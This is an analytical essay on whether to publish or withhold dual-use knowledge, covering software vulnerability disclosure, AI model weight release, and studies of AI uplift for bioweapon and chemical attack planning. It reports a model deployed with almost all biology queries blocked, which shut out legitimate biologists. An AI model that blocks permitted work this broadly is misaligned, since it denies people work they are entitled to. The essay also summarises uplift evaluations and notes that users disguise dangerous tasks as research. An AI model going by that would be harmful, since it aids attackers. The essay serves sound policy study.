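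The computer scientist Ross Anderson proved in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under certain assumptions, openness in software favours neither attackers nor defenders. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he explains that the proof starts from a theory of how testing improves software. Testers find the easy bugs first, so progress slows. After t tests, the chance that the next one will expose a security failure is about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code.

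Suppose a vendor hides its source code, and that this makes every bug five times harder to find. If only attackers had this handicap, each of their attempts would succeed with a chance of K/5t. But if defenders have been testing without the source too, their t tests have removed only as many bugs as t/5 tests would have removed with it. The software is therefore five times worse, and the two effects cancel out:

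(1/5) × K/(t/5) = K/t

In the long run, the vendor gains nothing from either secrecy or openness. This result assumes that there are many independent bugs, that people find them at random and that somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson did not think these assumptions held in practice. He wanted to draw attention to the ways they fail, because those failures determine which side openness helps.

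Fixes are often late. According to an earlier study that Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. When Anderson was writing, most attacks over networks used published flaws for which a patch was available. In those cases, attackers benefited from the disclosure, and the victims had not yet applied the patch.

Bugs can also be related, so finding one leads to others. Banks protected cash machine PINs with specialised processors that few people outside the industry had examined in about twenty years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, which made the technology largely ineffective. Obscurity had delayed the attacks, but the design had not improved in that time. Citibank tried to restore the secrecy in February 2003 by asking a court to stop reporting of flaws in cash machine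 systems. In response, Anderson and his colleagues published their findings just before the hearing, and people downloaded the report more than 110,000 times.

Attackers have a further advantage if a program has very many obscure bugs, because they need only one. Anderson imagines a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, and has only a 0.1 per cent chance of having found the one the attacker uses.

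More searching by both sides can nevertheless help defenders eventually. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model ground invasions and cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws. In both models, growth in investment by both sides favours attack when investment is low and defence when it is high. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability p. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number 100 × p × (1 − p) on average. This average is 9 when p is 10 per cent, rises to 25 at 50 per cent, and falls back to 9 at 90 per cent.

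The example assumes a limited number of flaws, all equally hard to find. In Anderson's theory there is always another, harder bug, and the balance stays the same if both sides increase their effort equally. So a tool that greatly speeds up the search for flaws, such as a capable AI model, is more likely to favour defenders in the end if programs can run out of flaws worth finding. Adding new code makes running out less likely. Defenders must also get through the middle stage, when a temporary delay could be most useful because attackers have more flaws to use than before.

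### How long to wait

Under coordinated disclosure, the length of the period before publication affects how hard a software vendor works on a patch, and a longer period doesn't always produce a better one. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a social planner who sets the deadline and a vendor who responds to it. The vendor typically releases its patch later than is best for society, so the planner does best to shorten the period, and sometimes the patch arrives just as the deadline expires.

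Anderson's experience supports the idea that vendors waste time. One company spent an entire grace period arguing about which department was to blame for the flaw. Other vendors told their customers that attacks he and his colleagues had published were not important, and the customers did nothing.

Some users can protect themselves before a patch exists, for example by switching off the affected feature. Arora and colleagues find that such workarounds give the planner more leverage over the vendor, so the planner shortens the period further. But workarounds can increase the total harm, because users who can protect themselves leave those who cannot worse off. This is a problem for the argument that early publication lets people protect themselves, since large companies will often be much better at doing so than small ones.

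Attackers may learn from the patch as well. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game in which a vendor that releases an update also discloses the flaw, and users must decide whether the update is worth installing. In this game, disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can easily search for unknown flaws. If searching is hard, disclosure gives them a flaw they probably would not have found. The security researcher Eric Rescorla drew a more radical conclusion, which Anderson calls disturbing, that disclosing and fixing flaws might do more harm than good if they are numerous and unrelated. Fixing one would then hardly make a program safer, while publishing it would make every unpatched copy trivially easy to attack.

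Rescorla's conclusion depends on how soon attackers would rediscover the same flaws, which researchers can try to measure. The timing also matters when the secret is an AI model, though attackers have more ways to get a model than a flaw.

### A model of who is delayed

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) considers a laboratory deciding whether to release the weights of a dual-use AI model it has built. The model could help sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, but also ordinary defenders, such as the many independent software maintainers. If the laboratory withholds it, members of either group may still find an adequate substitute. They might build their own (rediscovery), steal the weights or use a comparable foreign model.

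Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays the same however long it has been looking. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers find one at a rate λS of 0.95 a year and defenders at a rate λD of 0.70 a year. The average waits are therefore 1/0.95, or 1.05 years, for attackers and 1/0.70, or 1.43 years, for defenders. Withholding the model delays defenders by about four and a half months more than attackers on average, but defenders would still find a substitute first about 42 per cent of the time.

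Time with the capability may matter more if it comes sooner, so Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ. A group that gets a substitute at time T and keeps it for ever has a discounted time with the capability of e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over all possible waiting times gives

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

for a group that finds substitutes at rate λ. Subtracting the defenders' figure from the attackers' and simplifying gives

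gap = (λS − λD) / ((λS + ρ)(λD + ρ))

The denominator is always positive, so restriction gives attackers more discounted time with the capability exactly when λS is greater than λD. With an illustrative discount rate of 0.05, the gap is 0.25 / (1.00 × 0.75), or about 0.33 discounted years. Commey's baseline discount rate of 0.35 reduces the gap to about 0.18. Immediate release would reduce it to zero if both groups could use the model right away.

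If the only purpose of restriction is to keep defenders ahead, a gap in the attackers' favour is a strong objection to it. But release is not necessarily better, because restriction still delays the attackers. At the baseline rates, about 61 per cent of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute within a year, compared with about 50 per cent of defenders. Releasing the model would give it to the other 39 per cent of attackers and the other 50 per cent of defenders. If it were equally useful to both, defenders would gain more.

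Release can easily favour attackers instead. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to attackers, so release adds slightly more to their expected capability after a year than to the defenders'. In another, defenders find substitutes faster, at a rate of 1.5 a year against 0.2, and release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability as to the defenders'.

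### The chance that a head start works

The laboratory could also give the model to selected defenders first and release it publicly at a later time τ. This is the idea behind the defender-first programmes of 2026. The model protects no one until defenders have used it to find weaknesses and put repairs in place. Suppose they finish this work at a rate μ. The head start succeeds if they finish before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

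The chance that defenders finish at about time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−λS t). Multiplying these and adding up the results for every moment from 0 to τ gives the chance of success:

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

This matches Commey's Proposition 5. The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the laboratory never released the model, and the part in brackets allows for the deadline. If defenders take six months on average, so that μ is 2 a year, and λS is 0.95, the results are:

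| Time before public release | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% |
| 6 months | 52% |
| 1 year | 64% |
| No release | 68% |

Most of the benefit of a delay comes in the first year. Helping defenders work faster can help more than giving them more time. Doubling their speed raises their chance of success within three months from 35 to 57 per cent, while doubling the time to six months raises it only to 52 per cent. Commey's baseline has slightly faster defenders, with μ at 2.5, which gives 42 per cent for three months and 70 per cent for a year. A year's head start is nearly worthless if defenders take two years on average and attackers only three months. Defenders then succeed 11 per cent of the time, and no extension could raise that above one in nine.

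The formula leaves out repairs that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders. Adding the leak rate to the rate at which attackers find substitutes roughly corrects for leaks. With 0.5 leaks to attackers a year, the chance of success over a year would fall from 64 to 56 per cent. If instead there were no leaks but a fifth of the repairs failed, it would fall to about 51 per cent. The formula also treats success as all or nothing, although a repair that arrives after attackers have the capability can still prevent later attacks.

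### Why restriction can still win

Neither formula covers casual attackers, who will misuse a model if it is easy to get but have little ability to steal or build one. Almost none of them would have a substitute if the model were not released, so restriction can stop nearly all of them. The formulas also don't account for release being irreversible. A laboratory that withholds a model can still release it later, but nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

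Commey includes both of these in a fuller comparison of four policies, which also counts the value of having many independent defenders and the wider benefits of access, such as privacy and competition. Commey scored the policies under baseline assumptions, then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs to see how often each policy came out best. A further test varied the inputs more widely.

| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Best in main test | Best in wider test |
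|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for selected defenders, then public release with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Immediate public release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Managed access without public release | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate public release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

So at the baseline, a delay for defenders' benefit narrowly wins, even though attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do. The best delay was 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. The percentages describe the combinations Commey chose, not the probability that a policy is right. Managed access does much better in the wider test only because that test includes more extreme assumptions.

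In the main test, managed access was best in only 2.5 per cent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse, but in 38.2 per cent in the highest quarter. The speed of sophisticated attackers made less difference. Managed access was best in 25.3 per cent of combinations where they were slowest to find substitutes and in 12.9 per cent where they were fastest. Much of the case for restriction in this model therefore depends on limiting casual misuse, which weakens the objection, often made by opponents of restriction, that capable adversaries will get the technology anyway.

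For the same reason, safeguards can be worthwhile even if an expert can remove them. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can always remove them, but that they still deter 62 per cent of casual misuse at the baseline. The safeguards also make the model 13 per cent less useful for defence. If casual misuse is rare, this loss can outweigh the benefit, so minimal restrictions are sometimes the best option.

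Restriction is hardest to justify when a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Withholding another model leaves the state's capability unchanged and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding it can be worthwhile only if this prevents enough casual misuse or permanent harm to outweigh the loss to defenders.

Commey chose all the rates in these calculations for illustration, not from data, and nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers or ordinary defenders take to find an adequate substitute. Public release dates are a poor guide to these times because people may not be able to run a model they can download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model 11 days after announcing it, but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A state agency may have those chips ready, but a small hospital probably does not.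 When Commey allowed for such delays at the baseline, immediate release with safeguards beat a head start for selected defenders only if defenders in general could put the model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers could.

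## How much an attacker gains from knowledge alone

Attackers can have knowledge without being able to use it, just as a hospital may download a powerful AI model but have no hardware to run it on. The wider this gap between knowledge and ability, the less anyone gains by keeping knowledge from attackers. In biology the gap has been wide. Researchers disagree about how much skill an attacker needs and whether AI can now supply it.

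### Why published methods fail in new hands

Scientists leave much out of their papers, often because they don't realise readers won't know it. A newcomer who follows the instructions exactly can fail without understanding why. Two scholars of weapons programmes, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, have argued that this was a serious obstacle even for states. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also stresses how governments managed their programmes. Scientists pass on this tacit knowledge by working together, so a secret programme that keeps its teams apart can slow its own work. Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), criticises American threat assessments for concentrating on materials and technical information while neglecting the working practices that make a method succeed.

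Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think that others now rely too heavily on this obstacle. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, point out that the term covers very different things. Some tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. Some is muscle memory, and some belongs to a team whose members each know a part. They also estimate how long a beginner takes to learn various laboratory skills:

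| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring out small volumes of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

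According to Jia and colleagues, the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer new biological systems. But most of those people had teachers and a working laboratory, and an attacker working in secret might have neither. The figures are better evidence for Esvelt's worry that, if hundreds of thousands of people already have basic laboratory skills, knowledge may be the main thing the few dangerous ones among them lack.

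### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had ample money, trained scientists and access to the open scientific literature. Seiichi Endo, a virologist, led its biological programme, and other members worked on chemical weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) examines both efforts. Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, his team interviewed key members at length, including some on death row.

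The biological programme failed. The cult released what it had made in and around Tokyo more than once, and nobody is known to have died. The chemical programme was more successful. In June 1994 the cult attacked the city of Matsumoto with the nerve agent sarin, eventually killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo underground. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) reports that this attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500. By the cult's own standards it was only a partial success, because the factory the cult had built to make sarin on a large scale never worked properly.

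Danzig attributed the difference to skill. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his view that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". If he is right, hiding published methods would have made little difference to the cult's biologists, who failed even with access to the literature. It might have hindered the chemists more, but chemists had known about sarin for decades.

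This case doesn't easily support a general rule. The biologists might have failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, but also because of poor management, a bad choice of starting material or bad luck, and one case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. A similar cult with one better microbiologist might have succeeded. The programme also ended in 1995, long before cheap synthetic DNA or AI models. NTI notes that there are few cases to analyse. According to *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a bibliography on unconventional terrorism, those who discount the possibility of such attacks cite the cult's difficulties, while others cite it as the only terrorist group to have used chemical weapons with any success.

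*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior American figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. None did. This is some evidence that published knowledge isn't enough for such an attack, but it may only mean that few groups tried.

### Whether AI assembles the knowledge

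The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) states that general-purpose AI systems can combine and interpret complex information that is already on the internet and tailor advice to a particular activity. A model can therefore help an attacker turn scattered knowledge into something close to assembled knowledge without revealing anything that wasn't already public. How close depends on whether the advice is correct and whether the attacker can follow it.

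Early tests found that AI had little effect. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 people, in which GPT-4 improved accuracy on tasks related to creating biological threats at most mildly compared with the internet alone. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without AI. But RAND used only 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023, so its result is very weak evidence about current models.

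In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues found a much larger effect with models from mid-2025. They gave difficult problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, who worked on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Some participants could use several AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

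The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could have. Safeguards didn't seem to be the reason, since 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty obtaining dual-use information. The results are fairly strong evidence that AI can substitute for specialist knowledge on written questions, but weaker evidence about weapons, because answering hard questions correctly is only part of planning an attack.

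Amazon researchers and outside specialists ran a larger study of planning. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with limited scientific training wrote hypothetical attack plans. One group used only the internet, a second used an unreleased AI model from the start, and a third used the internet on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second day. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which people had used AI.

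Gupta and colleagues counted the model's help as material only if it improved scores by a statistically significant amount, and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only its help with radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a further test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The results for biology and chemistry are reassuring, but less so than they seem. A model could give real help and still fail such a strict test. In chemistry, for example, the model improved some non-scientific parts of existing plans. The experts rated its instruction as at least expert level in 69 per cent of the chemical plans and 19 per cent of the biological ones. So good instruction did not by itself make novices' plans much better than the internet did. Perhaps the internet was already enough, or perhaps novices couldn't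 tell which advice mattered. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts had to guess which would work.

### Whether AI supplies the skill

The best evidence about practical skill comes from a laboratory trial that the research organisation Active Site ran between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no technical guidance from staff, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

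Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further before they failed, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. That makes sense if much of the missing skill was physical, since it is easier to copy a movement from a video than from a written description.

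AI may still have helped despite this result. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

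The trial partly supports SecureBio's view of tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But most people with some of the skills could not complete the whole sequence. The trial was also easier than a real attempt would be, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they worked on separate tasks instead of connecting them into one process.

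A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice was also part of the problem. In one of the core tasks, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them in the laboratory. On the original count, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right pieces but only 12 succeeded, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks and AI chat transcripts, and found that many people had asked for several pieces, including wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and 4 more used the wrong joining method, so only 29 had any chance of success. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore up to 41 per cent (12 out of 29), instead of 21 per cent (12 out of 56).

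The 41 per cent figure may overstate the ability of novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory. But the finding matters for predictions about newer models, because Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. The next model can correct wrong answers, but it probably won't make up for a lack of laboratory training.

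Experts are better at noticing wrong answers, so they may gain more from AI. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety document that Anthropic published with the model in 2026, reports trials of how much AI helps people with virology protocols and catastrophic scenarios. Biologists with doctorates who used AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully viable. These were again exercises on paper, and the published laboratory trials seem to have tested only novices.

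### Assessments of newer models

The laboratory trial and Zhang and colleagues' study both used models that are now more than a year old. Anthropic announced its latest models on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Most of the evidence on models this recent comes from developers' own judgements, which draw on test results but also reflect a good deal of caution.

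Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The evidence included OpenAI's o3 outperforming 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and a trial in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. But Bengio and colleagues called the evidence of real-world help mixed and wanted larger studies. They also noted that researchers had paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones.

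Developers' assessments have since become more worrying. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged that the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon.

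This second judgement is harder to check. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to run larger trials with people, carry out independent assessments and develop new tests of whether a model can replace experts. As far as the outside reviewers knew, the newest automated test of this kind dated from May.

Another AI company reported a more reassuring result in November. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people used either Beam, the company's new model, or Moonshot's Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial is weak evidence for this because it had so few participants and one extreme score. Comparing two models is also a better test of whether Beam adds to what is already available than of how much either model helps beyond what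 the internet offers.

The people who gain most may be those who already have scientific training, rather than novices. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Such users probably want speed or knowledge from a neighbouring field. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that frontier models could also accelerate state weapons programmes, and that sophisticated users know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Anthropic therefore released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The block kept the knowledge from attackers who relied on the model, but also from ordinary biologists, including those working on defences.

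### Software needs much less skill

An attacker can run a working program for breaking into computers without understanding it, because whoever wrote it has already done the skilled work. If an attack fails, the attacker often finds out within seconds and can try again, while a novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed and still not know why.

Until recently, a skilled person had to write the program. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI had mainly sped up or scaled up existing kinds of cyberattack, and that it was unclear whether AI had enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own skill level. By September the newest models could do much more of the work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them in many well-protected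 systems, without a person guiding each step. An attacker with unrestricted access to such a model would not need to know of a flaw or have the skill to exploit it. The attacker would still have to choose a target and avoid getting caught, as in most crimes.

### As practical barriers weaken

Withholding knowledge prevents more harm when an attacker could readily use it. In an invented example, an attacker has the necessary materials but not the method, and would have a 5 per cent chance of success with it. Publishing the method raises the chance of a successful attack from zero to 5 per cent. If AI help or better training raised the attacker's chance of success with the method to 50 per cent, publishing it would do ten times as much expected harm. With a reliable software tool, the chance might be close to 100 per cent.

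The models that make withholding more valuable also make it harder. If a model can assemble a method from scattered papers, keeping back any one paper achieves little unless it contains something the model can't find or work out elsewhere. Controls on publication would then have to be combined with controls on the models, such as keeping some data out of their training. The controls on models would have to stop trained people as well as novices, although trained people can more easily pass for legitimate users.

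Control of materials also becomes more important, and forecasters seem to expect such barriers to keep mattering. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

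## Software: publishing, delaying or hoarding knowledge of flaws

Attacks on software need little besides knowledge, which makes software a good test of whether controlling knowledge works. It also offers better evidence than biology, because researchers can count thousands of attacks and repairs.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is code or a technique that uses the vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the program that fixes the mistake. A patch protects only the computers it is installed on. It also reveals the vulnerability, because anyone who compares the program before and after the change can see where the mistake was. Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day if attackers find it before the public learns of it, usually when no patch exists.

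### From secrecy to a 90-day deadline

In the early 1990s, people who found vulnerabilities mostly told the vendor or CERT, a coordination centre the American government funded after a self-spreading program disrupted the early internet in 1988. CERT usually published nothing until a patch was ready, and some vendors took a very long time to write one. In 1993 frustrated researchers and administrators started Bugtraq, a mailing list on which members published full details, often with working exploits. Vendors hated it, and in 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response, complained of "information anarchy".

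Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise that gives the vendor time to write a patch and a deadline that encourages it to hurry. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Google's Project Zero, which searches for vulnerabilities in widely used products, including other companies' products, chose 90 days when it began in 2014. Many other finders adopted the same period.

Until 13 November 2026, if a vendor patched a vulnerability within 90 days, Project Zero waited up to 30 more days for users to install the patch before publishing the details (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). It now publishes 90 days after reporting a vulnerability, whether or not a patch exists. This period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

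For now, the change is harder on slow vendors than on fast ones. Under the old rule, details of a flaw patched on day 90 would have been published on day 120, and details of one patched on day 47 would have been published on day 77. Both would now be published on day 90, so the slower vendor loses 30 days and the faster one gains 13. But from 2028, a vendor that still takes 47 days will see the details published 17 days before its patch is ready.

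Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has some exceptions. The team waits only seven days if attackers are already using a vulnerability against real users. It can also wait longer if publication would cause very widespread harm that a delay could help prevent, and has done so five times in 12 years. *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) mentions the processor vulnerabilities Spectre and Meltdown as examples. The policy makes no exception for less severe vulnerabilities. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm an attack does, but not how likely attackers are to find the vulnerability.

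Before Project Zero chose this schedule, vendors warned it that a sudden change would expose users while they were still improving their processes. They also objected that a harsh deadline might lead vendors to fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe ones from other people, or to give up on meeting the deadline. These objections are reasonable, and a shorter deadline puts pressure on a vendor only if the vendor has some chance of meeting it.

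### What happens when a vulnerability becomes public

The case for deadlines assumes that vendors work faster when publication has happened or is close. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this with records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that public disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe vulnerabilities, and open-source vendors responded faster than closed-source ones.

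The raw data are less clear. The Shape of Code (2016) used data released by Arora and colleagues to plot how long vulnerabilities from 2001 to 2003 went without a patch, and the pattern seems to conflict with the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. But a simple comparison can easily mislead, since finders may go public because a vendor has ignored them, which would make slow vendors overrepresented among the public cases. The statistical estimate is probably the better guide, but it describes vendors of more than twenty years ago, before automatic updates were common.

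Publication also helps attackers. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured attacks before and after disclosure on 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They took malicious files that Symantec had linked to known vulnerabilities and searched earlier download records for them. If a file had appeared before the vulnerability was public, attackers must have been using a zero-day.

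They found 18 such vulnerabilities between 2008 and 2011, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as zero-days. Attackers had used them in secret for an average of 312 days, and in one case for 30 months. For 15 of the 18, these early attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. But Conficker, a self-spreading program, infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before the vulnerability it exploited became public.

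After disclosure, attacks rose between 2-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the vulnerability. Other attackers evidently learned from the publication or reused existing exploits. Of the vulnerabilities that attackers first used after disclosure, 42 per cent were under attack within 30 days.

The largest increases may be overstated, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, and antivirus companies get much better at recognising an exploit once the vulnerability is public. Their method also missed many attacks through websites and documents, and some aimed at very few organisations. Even so, disclosure seems to replace a few quiet attacks on chosen victims with far more attacks on whoever has not installed the patch.

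But attackers already had all 18 vulnerabilities, so keeping them secret would mainly have kept them from defenders. Disclosure also makes an attacker's secret less valuable. Bilge and Dumitras note that some buyers paid for exploits in instalments that stopped once a patch appeared. In 2011 the attackers who broke into the security company RSA sent their malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the vulnerability became public, apparently to use it as much as possible while it still worked.

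A vulnerability usually becomes public eventually under either policy, so comparing immediate with delayed publication is more useful. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on vulnerabilities that finders disclosed in full with attacks on those they disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made a first attack more likely at any given time, and made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population. It made attacks come earlier but did not change their total volume.

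So delay did not make attackers lose interest. Its benefit depends on how many defenders install a patch before the attacks arrive. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many other vulnerabilities. They suggest that attackers may deliberately choose busy periods, when defenders are overloaded.

Defenders have often been slower than attackers after disclosure. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 15 months of data in which attackers exploited vulnerabilities faster than defenders patched them for about nine months, and defenders were ahead for six. The timing of exploit releases could help either side. But some organisations cannot or do not install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw, however the finder times the disclosure.

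### How often somebody else finds the same vulnerability

A government or company that keeps a vulnerability secret risks someone else finding it. Two American research teams published very different estimates of this risk in 2017.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation obtained a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and the exploits written for them. Defense Daily's *RAND study finds zero day software vulnerabilities lifespan almost seven years* reports that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. About a quarter of the flaws stayed undisclosed for around nine and a half years or longer. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile within a year, and less than 1 per cent within 90 days. Threatpost's *Zero days have staying power* adds that most of the exploits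 took less than a month to write. On these figures, an exploit written in a few weeks can be useful for years, and Ablon and Bogart thought that stockpiling could be a reasonable choice.

In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Between 15 and 20 per cent were found and reported independently by at least two people within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20 per cent within 90 days, more than twenty times the RAND estimate for the same period.

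Much of the difference comes from what each team counted:

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A private collection of zero-days with working exploits | Vendors' records of reported vulnerabilities |
| What counted as rediscovery | An outsider found the vulnerability and made it public | Two or more people reported the same vulnerability |
| Rediscovered within a year | About 5.7% | 15–20% |
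| Likely bias | Too low, because it misses outsiders who also kept quiet | Too high for rare vulnerabilities, because many people search these programs with similar tools |

People who write exploits for secret use also have good reason to choose vulnerabilities that others are unlikely to find. Bug hunters who report to vendors often want a quick reward, so they look where vulnerabilities are easier to find. The RAND figure is therefore probably more accurate for a spy agency's best secret vulnerabilities, and the higher figure for ordinary vulnerabilities that have been reported and await a patch. Neither figure measures the most relevant risk, that a malicious person finds the vulnerability and tells nobody.

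Herr and his co-authors also suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be vulnerabilities that the American government held and others rediscovered. That estimate relies on a guess about how many the government held, so it is much less reliable than their count of duplicate reports.

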